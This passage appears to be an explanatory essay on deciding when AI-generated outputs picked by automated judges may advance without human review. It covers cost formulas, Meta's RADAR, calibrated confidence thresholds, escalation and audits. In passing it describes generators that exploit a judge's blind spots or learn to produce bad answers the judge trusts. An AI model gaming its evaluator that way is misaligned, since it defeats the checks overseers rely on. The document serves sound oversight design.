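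Another objection is that errors compound when winners become the starting point for later work. A loop that optimises prompts can keep a worse prompt because of a lucky score, and every later version then builds on it. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including poor ones, and that for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. McCarthy, however, claims that since late 2024 correctness rather than error has compounded in agents' long coding projects.

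Both can be right, depending on how well each system removes old faults. Suppose agents add 10 faults a week and a weekly clean-up removes a share c of those present. The total settles where removals equal additions:

faults = 10 / c

With c = 0.2, the code settles at 50 faults, and with c = 0.05, at 200. Lopopolo's team replaced its Friday cleanups with agents that look for known bad patterns and submit corrections, which raises c for those patterns. For a fault that no check recognises, c is zero, so such faults accumulate as long as the agents keep working. Compounding is therefore an argument against advancing winners automatically when nobody is looking for new kinds of fault, but it doesn't show that a person must read every winner.

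Less thorough review may also give people less practice and make them worse reviewers later, a feedback loop described in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The hypothesis is reasonable, but it is based on developers' online discussions, and the paper does not measure skill. A team that plans to escalate its hardest cases to people should still consider how those people will stay in practice.

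### Who answers for the result

Someone has to be able to explain a harmful decision, correct it and, if necessary, pay compensation. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rule, adopted by a team that builds security infrastructure, reverses how we assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

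One reply is that a signature does little good if nobody has read the work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A manager who chose the tests, set the thresholds and can halt the system may be more accountable in practice than a reviewer who routinely approves work without reading it. Accountability therefore requires someone to be responsible for the automatic process, but it doesn't always require someone to read each output. People may still have a strong claim to a human decision about their medical diagnosis or benefit payment.

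*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and override or stop them. With some exceptions, it also requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. An annotated copy of the article gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety law.

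### Where the two sides disagree

Few people on either side would defend advancing an important output based on a single automated judge's score. The two sides disagree mostly about whether human reviewers catch errors that automated judges miss, how much harm an undetected bad output does, and whether the judges improve faster than the outputs they judge.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. When a person and an AI system reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases (78 percent). The researchers also gave three AI reviewers changes on which people had raised 1,912 concerns. The best reviewer found 3.9 percent of these concerns, and all three together found 6.9 percent. People commented much more often than AI systems on what was missing, and much less often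 on formatting. These files have no tests, and the main question in reviewing them is often whether a rule should exist.

These percentages exaggerate the advantage of human review, because a comparison that starts from human concerns leaves out faults that only the AI found. A second human reviewer would also miss many of the first one's concerns. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), some of the 45 scientists who assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals said that AI reviewers had found problems in a study's code that the human reviewers had missed. People and automated judges seem to catch different faults, so human review is most valuable for questions of purpose, relevance and omission, which tests rarely cover.

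People often disagree about whether review is worth the time because they have different products in mind. In the example of the financial brief, if an undetected error loses 10 hours, a full check saves time on average when the error rate is above 4.5 percent. The threshold is 45 percent if the error loses one hour, and 0.45 percent if it loses 100. Someone who maintains an internal tool and someone who runs a hospital system can therefore agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether to review.

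It is less clear whether judges will keep up with generators. Newer models find many more planted errors than older ones did, but the same progress improves generators, whose remaining errors may be harder to detect. Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are bad and the judge passes 4 of them. A better generator then produces 5 bad outputs per 100, but they are subtle and the judge passes half. The rate of bad outputs that pass falls from 4 to 2.5 per 100, but if the team also triples its output, the total rises from 4 to 7.5. A team can track both the rate and the total by repeating its audit whenever the generator or the judge changes.

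## Setting a rule for when the winner advances

Whether a person should read a winner before it advances depends first on what review costs and what it prevents. Review pays for itself when

p × c × L > R,

where p is the chance that the winner is bad, c is the chance that a reviewer catches a bad one, L is the loss if it advances, and R is the cost of a review. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of bad outputs, a bad output that advances costs $2,000, and a review costs $40. If 5 percent of winners are bad, each review prevents an average loss of $60, so it pays. If 2 percent are bad, it prevents only $24 and doesn't pay. The break-even error rate is 3.3 percent.

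Reviewers also reject good outputs. If they wrongly reject a share f of these, and each mistake costs G in rework and delay, the condition becomes

p × c × L > R + (1 − p) × f × G.

If f is 10 percent (about the rate at which the experts in Dong and colleagues' study objected to sound scores) and G is $300, wrongful rejections add $28.50 to the cost of a review when 5 percent of winners are bad. The review then costs $68.50 and prevents $60 in losses, so it is no longer worth doing. The break-even error rate rises to 5.7 percent.

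The average loss from a bad output has to include rare disasters. If one bad output in 50 costs $100,000 and the rest cost $2,000, the average loss is $3,960. Ignoring wrongful rejections, review is then worth its $40 cost even at a 2 percent error rate, because it prevents an expected loss of $47.52.

A team can also apply the comparison to each kind of request separately. Suppose 2 percent of winners are bad, but half of the bad ones come from the tenth of requests that involve payments. With the original loss of $2,000, reviewing the winner for a payment request prevents an average loss of $120, while reviewing any other winner prevents about $13. The sensible rule is to review the winners for payment requests and let the others advance.

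### The parts of a rule

Few software projects let automation approve its own work. In the agent-written pull requests that *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined, automation authorised only 54 merges, or 0.07 percent. At Meta, by contrast, a system called RADAR had reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams, Banga and colleagues described it in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026).

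RADAR first checks whether a change affects open-source code or code covered by financial-reporting law. Those changes always go to a person. For most AI-written changes, a trained model then estimates the risk of a production incident, and a language model reviews the code. The language model's confidence score must be at least 8 out of 10, and it must place every edit in a category known to be safe, such as removing unused code. Any sign of risk sends the change to a human reviewer.

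The reasons human reviewers give for putting off reading AI-written pull requests suggest further gates. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 64.9 percent of respondents named a vague description, 51.0 percent named missing tests for changed behaviour, and 39.7 percent named failing checks that nobody had tried to fix. A program can detect the last two before any judge runs.

A winner should meet an absolute threshold as well as finish first. RADAR's risk threshold is a percentile, and for some trusted sources, the 50 percent of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify. If the system calculates percentiles from current changes, half will still qualify even if they are all worse than before. A team should therefore use labelled examples to set a fixed score threshold.

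If no candidate meets the threshold, the system should choose none. Let q be the chance that the winner is good and V the value of advancing a good output. Advancing beats choosing none when qV > (1 − q)L, which means

q > L / (L + V).

If a good patch is worth $100 and a bad one costs $2,000, the winner should be at least about 95 percent likely to be good before it advances. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses the same relation between payoffs and confidence to score language models that may decline to answer. At a confidence threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, or 19 points when t is 95 percent.

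A prompt that lets the judge answer "none" should state penalties that match the real losses. The prompts in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) offered 4 points for a correct answer and deducted at most 2 for a wrong one. With those payoffs, declining scores better only when the chance of being right is below one third, and that threshold would be far too lenient for merging code.

Staged release limits the damage from errors that pass every check. RADAR waits before merging an approved AI-written change so that a person can still reject it. It also caps the number of changes an AI agent can make from each preset prompt at between 10 and 2,000 a day. A new version can then go to a few users first, if someone has tested the procedure for undoing it.

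The changes RADAR reviewed had a third of the reversal rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. This is weak evidence that skipping human review is harmless, because RADAR is designed for changes that are unlikely to cause incidents anyway. The figures also cover every change RADAR reviewed, not just those it merged. A fair test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or a human reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) points to the main danger of letting low-risk changes skip human review, which is that a high-risk change misclassified as low-risk would miss the review it needed.

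### When to escalate

A system can escalate when judges disagree or when one judge's scores vary between calls. In Landesberg's routing test, the margin between the top two scores was little better than chance as a signal for escalating. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses disagreement between a judge's answers when it sees the same two candidates in both orders. It averages the judge's probability that candidate A is better over both orders, then calculates the entropy of that average, which measures how evenly the judge is split. Probabilities of 95 and 90 percent for A give a low entropy of 0.27, while 90 and 30 percent give 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69.

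They tested how well this signal separated wrong verdicts from right ones, using four open-weight judges and three benchmarks. They measured the chance that a wrong verdict had a higher uncertainty score than a right one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal. Entropy scored between 0.69 and 0.82. The judges' stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50, even though it often had a smaller average calibration error. Good calibration isn't enough for deciding which verdicts to escalate, because a judge that always reports 75 percent confidence and is right 75 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't identify the doubtful cases.

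When a judge is uncertain, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, have it search the web and reconsider. They flag the case for human review only if the judge is still uncertain. With a permitted error rate of 20 percent, one judge accepted about 45 percent of trivia answers without searching. This approach suits factual questions, where missing information often causes the uncertainty.

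Another option is to send uncertain cases to a stronger judge. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) passed chatbot comparisons from cheap models to GPT-4 only when the cheap models were not confident. With a target of 80 percent agreement with people, the chain decided 77.6 percent of cases at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. People also agreed with one another less on the undecided cases (81.5 percent, compared with 90.2 percent on the rest). A single reviewer's verdict on an undecided case is therefore less reliable than usual, so important ones may need two reviewers.

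### Bounding the error rate among accepted outputs

A confidence score needs a threshold, and choosing one by eye gives no assurance about future errors. Jung and colleagues' method sets the threshold from labelled examples. They designed it for verdicts on which of two answers people prefer, but the same steps can bound the share of bad outputs among accepted winners:

1. Choose α, the highest acceptable share of bad outputs among those accepted, and δ, the acceptable chance that the calibration data mislead.
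2. Draw requests at random from those the system will handle, run the whole selection step on each and have people label the winner good or bad.
3. Record the confidence score for each winner, and fix a list of thresholds in advance, from strictest to most lenient.
4. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted winners, n, and the bad ones among them, k. Find the largest error rate at which k or fewer bad outputs would still occur with probability δ or more. This is the upper bound on the true error rate.
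5. If the bound is at most α, move to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.
6. Escalate every winner below that threshold, or choose none.

The following invented example has 500 labelled winners, with α and δ both set at 5 percent:

| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Bad | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% |
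| 0.90 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 15 | 3.8% | 5.7% |

The method sets the threshold at 0.85, which accepts 60 percent of the winners. The observed error rate at 0.80 is also below 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be above 5 percent. Jung and colleagues tested thresholds chosen from observed rates alone on a set of summaries, with a target of 90 percent agreement. For GPT-4, these thresholds met the target in only 47.5 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their full method met it in 90.8 percent of splits, in line with the δ of 10 percent they had set, and decided 55.7 percent of the cases.

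Step 5 tests thresholds in a fixed order because picking the best of many bounds would reintroduce the winner's curse. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most cases. The paper's basic guarantee holds for a pair fixed in advance, and a stricter version divides δ by the number of pairs to allow for the search. With 10,000 pairs, certifying a 5 percent error rate would take at least 238 accepted cases without an error, compared with 59 for a single pair.

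### Guarantees that hold on average

Other methods accept more outputs but promise less. *SCOPE* accepts the most lenient threshold at which

k ≤ αn − 1.

In the example, this rule allows up to 19 bad outputs among the 400 accepted at a threshold of 0.80. There were 15, so it accepts this threshold, which the stricter method rejects. The rule guarantees that the error rate stays within α on average over possible calibration sets. In tests with α at 10 percent, the average error rate was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent, so many individual calibrations probably exceeded 10 percent. The high-probability guarantee is better for a team that calibrates once and uses the threshold for months.

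Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, select from a batch of outputs, such as a day's AI-written radiology reports. They train a model to predict each report's quality and compare its predictions with those for a separate set of labelled reports. Each new report gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of bad labelled reports that score at least as high) / (number of labelled reports + 1).

A report has a small p-value when few bad reports look as good as it does. For a batch of m reports, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th one is at most αk/m, and selects the first k reports. Experts read the rest. With 199 labelled reports, 100 new ones and an α of 10 percent, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the method selects either no reports or at least five. The guarantee again applies to an average, this time the average share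 of bad reports among those selected.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns about another difference between guarantees. Some bound the chance that a system answers and is wrong, rather than the error rate among its answers. If a system answers 10 percent of requests and gets half of those wrong, the chance that it answers and is wrong is only 5 percent, but the error rate among its answers is 50 percent.

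All these methods can meet a strict error target by accepting very few of the judge's decisions. With *SCOPE*, Llama 3.1 70B decided 54 percent of the comparisons on MT-Bench when the permitted error rate was 10 percent, but only 7 percent when it was 5 percent. A weak judge may therefore leave nearly all the comparisons for people to decide, even if its guarantee is valid.

### What the guarantee assumes

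For the original task of comparing answers, Jung and colleagues' guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

P(judge agrees with people, given that its confidence meets the threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

This assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The other methods need a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and future cases together would not change their joint probabilities.

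The guarantee covers accepted requests as a group, so an error rate of 5 percent could mean 1 percent on nine tenths of them and 41 percent on the rest. A team can calibrate each kind of request separately, as the group-conditional methods listed in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) do, but every group then needs its own labels. The guarantee also assumes the labels are correct and counts a trivial error the same as a disastrous one.

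The guarantee fails if a team calibrates the threshold on ordinary outputs and then applies it to best-of-N winners. For example, the earlier judge with a blind spot gives very high scores to the 2 percent of candidates that have a flaw. If 40 percent of single outputs meet the threshold, one in 20 of those is flawed. But when the system picks the best of 16, the winner is flawed 28 percent of the time. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains more generally that selection can destroy the exchangeability between calibration and test cases. Calibrating on winners chosen with the same N avoids this, because the calibration winners are then comparable with new ones.

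Using the calibration data to choose the judge or the confidence score causes a similar problem. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) solves it by using one sample to choose the score and another to recalibrate.

Having many candidates may also cause problems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that Jung and colleagues' approach met its target in 82 percent of random splits with 5 candidates, but in only 50 percent with 20. They attribute the drop to confidence scores that no longer track accuracy. In theory, however, poor scores should make the method accept fewer cases without breaking its guarantee. Its error rate can exceed α only if it passes the first threshold whose true error rate is too high, and the chance of that is at most δ. Random variation in the test data could explain some of the missed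 targets, but probably not misses in half the splits.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. In one test with GPT-OSS-120B, agreement averaged 85 percent across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that average and spread, at most about one split in six could have missed the 81 percent target, but the paper reports that 24 percent did.

Li and colleagues address this by first finding a shortlist that usually contains people's favourite, then accepting the judge's choice only if it leads the rest of the shortlist by enough. If each stage is 90 percent reliable, the combined method guarantees 81 percent agreement with people's favourite, provided the favourite is not missing from the shortlist more often when the judge is confident. The shortlist is useful even without the second stage, because a reviewer can read three candidates instead of 20.

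Changing the generator also breaks the assumption, but the method can still meet its target. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. The method still met its target more than 90 percent of the time, though it decided slightly fewer cases. A generator trained against the judge could be much harder to handle, because it may have learned to write bad answers that the judge is confident about. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), none of the usual confidence scores has a guarantee that still holds after a change of model, prompt or domain. A team should therefore recalibrate after any such change.

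### Random audits

Once winners advance unread, a team needs to keep checking a random sample of them. If reviewers find no bad outputs among n, the 95 percent upper bound on the true error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of 300 outputs is bad, the upper bound on the rate of bad outputs is about 1 percent, compared with about 5 percent if none of 60 is bad. One bad output in 300 raises the bound to 1.6 percent, and three raise it to 2.6 percent.

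These bounds assume that the auditor catches every bad output. If an auditor who catches 60 percent of bad outputs finds none in a sample of 300, the true rate is probably below 1.7 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent would take a sample of about 500. Auditors should therefore have more time than ordinary reviewers and should not see the judge's score. Teams can measure an auditor's catch rate by mixing in outputs with known faults.

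A second automated judge can extend the audit if people measure its mistakes first. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set and corrects for them when testing a model's failure rate. Suppose the second judge flags 70 percent of bad outputs and 5 percent of good ones. If it flags 8 percent of everything that advanced, the estimated error rate is

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 4.6 percent.

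The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the judge really flags 6 percent of good outputs, the answer drops to 3.1 percent.

A long record of clean audits gives little protection against a sudden change. If a new generator raises the error rate to 10 percent, a weekly sample of ten outputs has a 65 percent chance of including at least one bad one in the first week. If the rate rises only to 3 percent, the chance is 26 percent.

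Some findings should suspend automatic advance at once:

- One severe failure of a kind that the gates were supposed to prevent.
- More bad outputs than the permitted rate can plausibly explain. At a permitted rate of 2 percent, five or more in a sample of 100 would happen by chance only about 5 percent of the time.
- A change to the generator, judge, prompt, tools or kind of request, until the team has recalibrated.
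- A sharp rise in winning scores or in the share of winners accepted, since either can mean that the generator has found a weakness in the judge.
- A failed attempt to undo a release.

An isolated minor error is not a reason to suspend automatic advancement. At a true error rate of 1 percent, a team that audits ten outputs a week will almost certainly find an error within a year, and stopping each time would make the permitted rate meaningless. A team can also suspend only the part of the system that caused the problem. In RADAR, each preset prompt handles one type of code change, and its changes can merge unread only if the prompt's changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days.

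### A low-stakes and a high-stakes policy

Suppose a coding agent fixes small bugs in an internal sales dashboard. A bad fix costs about $200, because someone soon notices and reverses it. If a review costs $40 and catches 60 percent of bad fixes, reviewing every winner saves money only if more than a third of them are bad. The team decides to tolerate a 10 percent error rate. In the calibration example above, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.7 percent even at the most lenient threshold, so the team can use that threshold and let 80 percent of winners advance.

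Suppose a system drafts replies to patients' questions about their medication, and a harmful reply costs $50,000 on average. With the same review cost and catch rate, review saves money if more than 0.13 percent of replies are harmful. Showing that the rate is lower would take about 2,250 labelled replies with no harmful ones, so a pharmacist reads every reply.

| Part of the rule | Dashboard fixes | Medication replies |
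|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Four | Four |
| Gates | Existing tests pass; the fix changes only dashboard code and adds no permissions | Drug names and doses match the patient's record; no sign of an emergency |
| Threshold | Confidence of at least 0.80, calibrated on winners | Used only to choose which draft the pharmacist sees |
| No candidate qualifies | The request goes back to the queue | The pharmacist writes the reply |
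| Escalation | An engineer decides if the top two swap places when the judge sees them in reverse order | A second pharmacist decides if the first disagrees with the judge |
| Release | A tenth of users for a day, then everyone, with one-step reversal | After approval only, since nobody can recall advice that a patient has followed |
| Audit | Ten random fixes a week | Sixty random sent replies a month, plus drafts with planted errors |
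| Suspension | A data leak, or seven bad fixes in the last 30 audited | Any harmful reply stops the drafting system until the team finds the cause |

If the dashboard's true error rate were 10 percent, a given set of 30 fixes would include seven or more bad ones only 2.6 percent of the time. The engineer who handles escalated fixes should also read any new tests the agent wrote, since they may share the code's mistakes, as *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns.

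The pharmacist should record a verdict before seeing the judge's, to reduce automation bias. If 1 percent of drafts are harmful and the pharmacist catches 60 percent of those, about four in every 1,000 replies sent will still be harmful. A second pharmacist whose mistakes were independent of the first's would cost another $40 per reply and prevent a further $120 of loss, so a second reading of every reply is worth the cost as long as more than about 0.33 percent of drafts are harmful.

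Some replies could still go out without staff reading them first. If a patient asks when a prescription is due for renewal, a program can copy the date from the record into a sentence that a pharmacist has approved. RADAR makes a similar exception for code changes made by a fixed procedure that doesn't use a language model, because people have already approved the procedure. The team would still audit the renewal replies, since the date in the record may be wrong.
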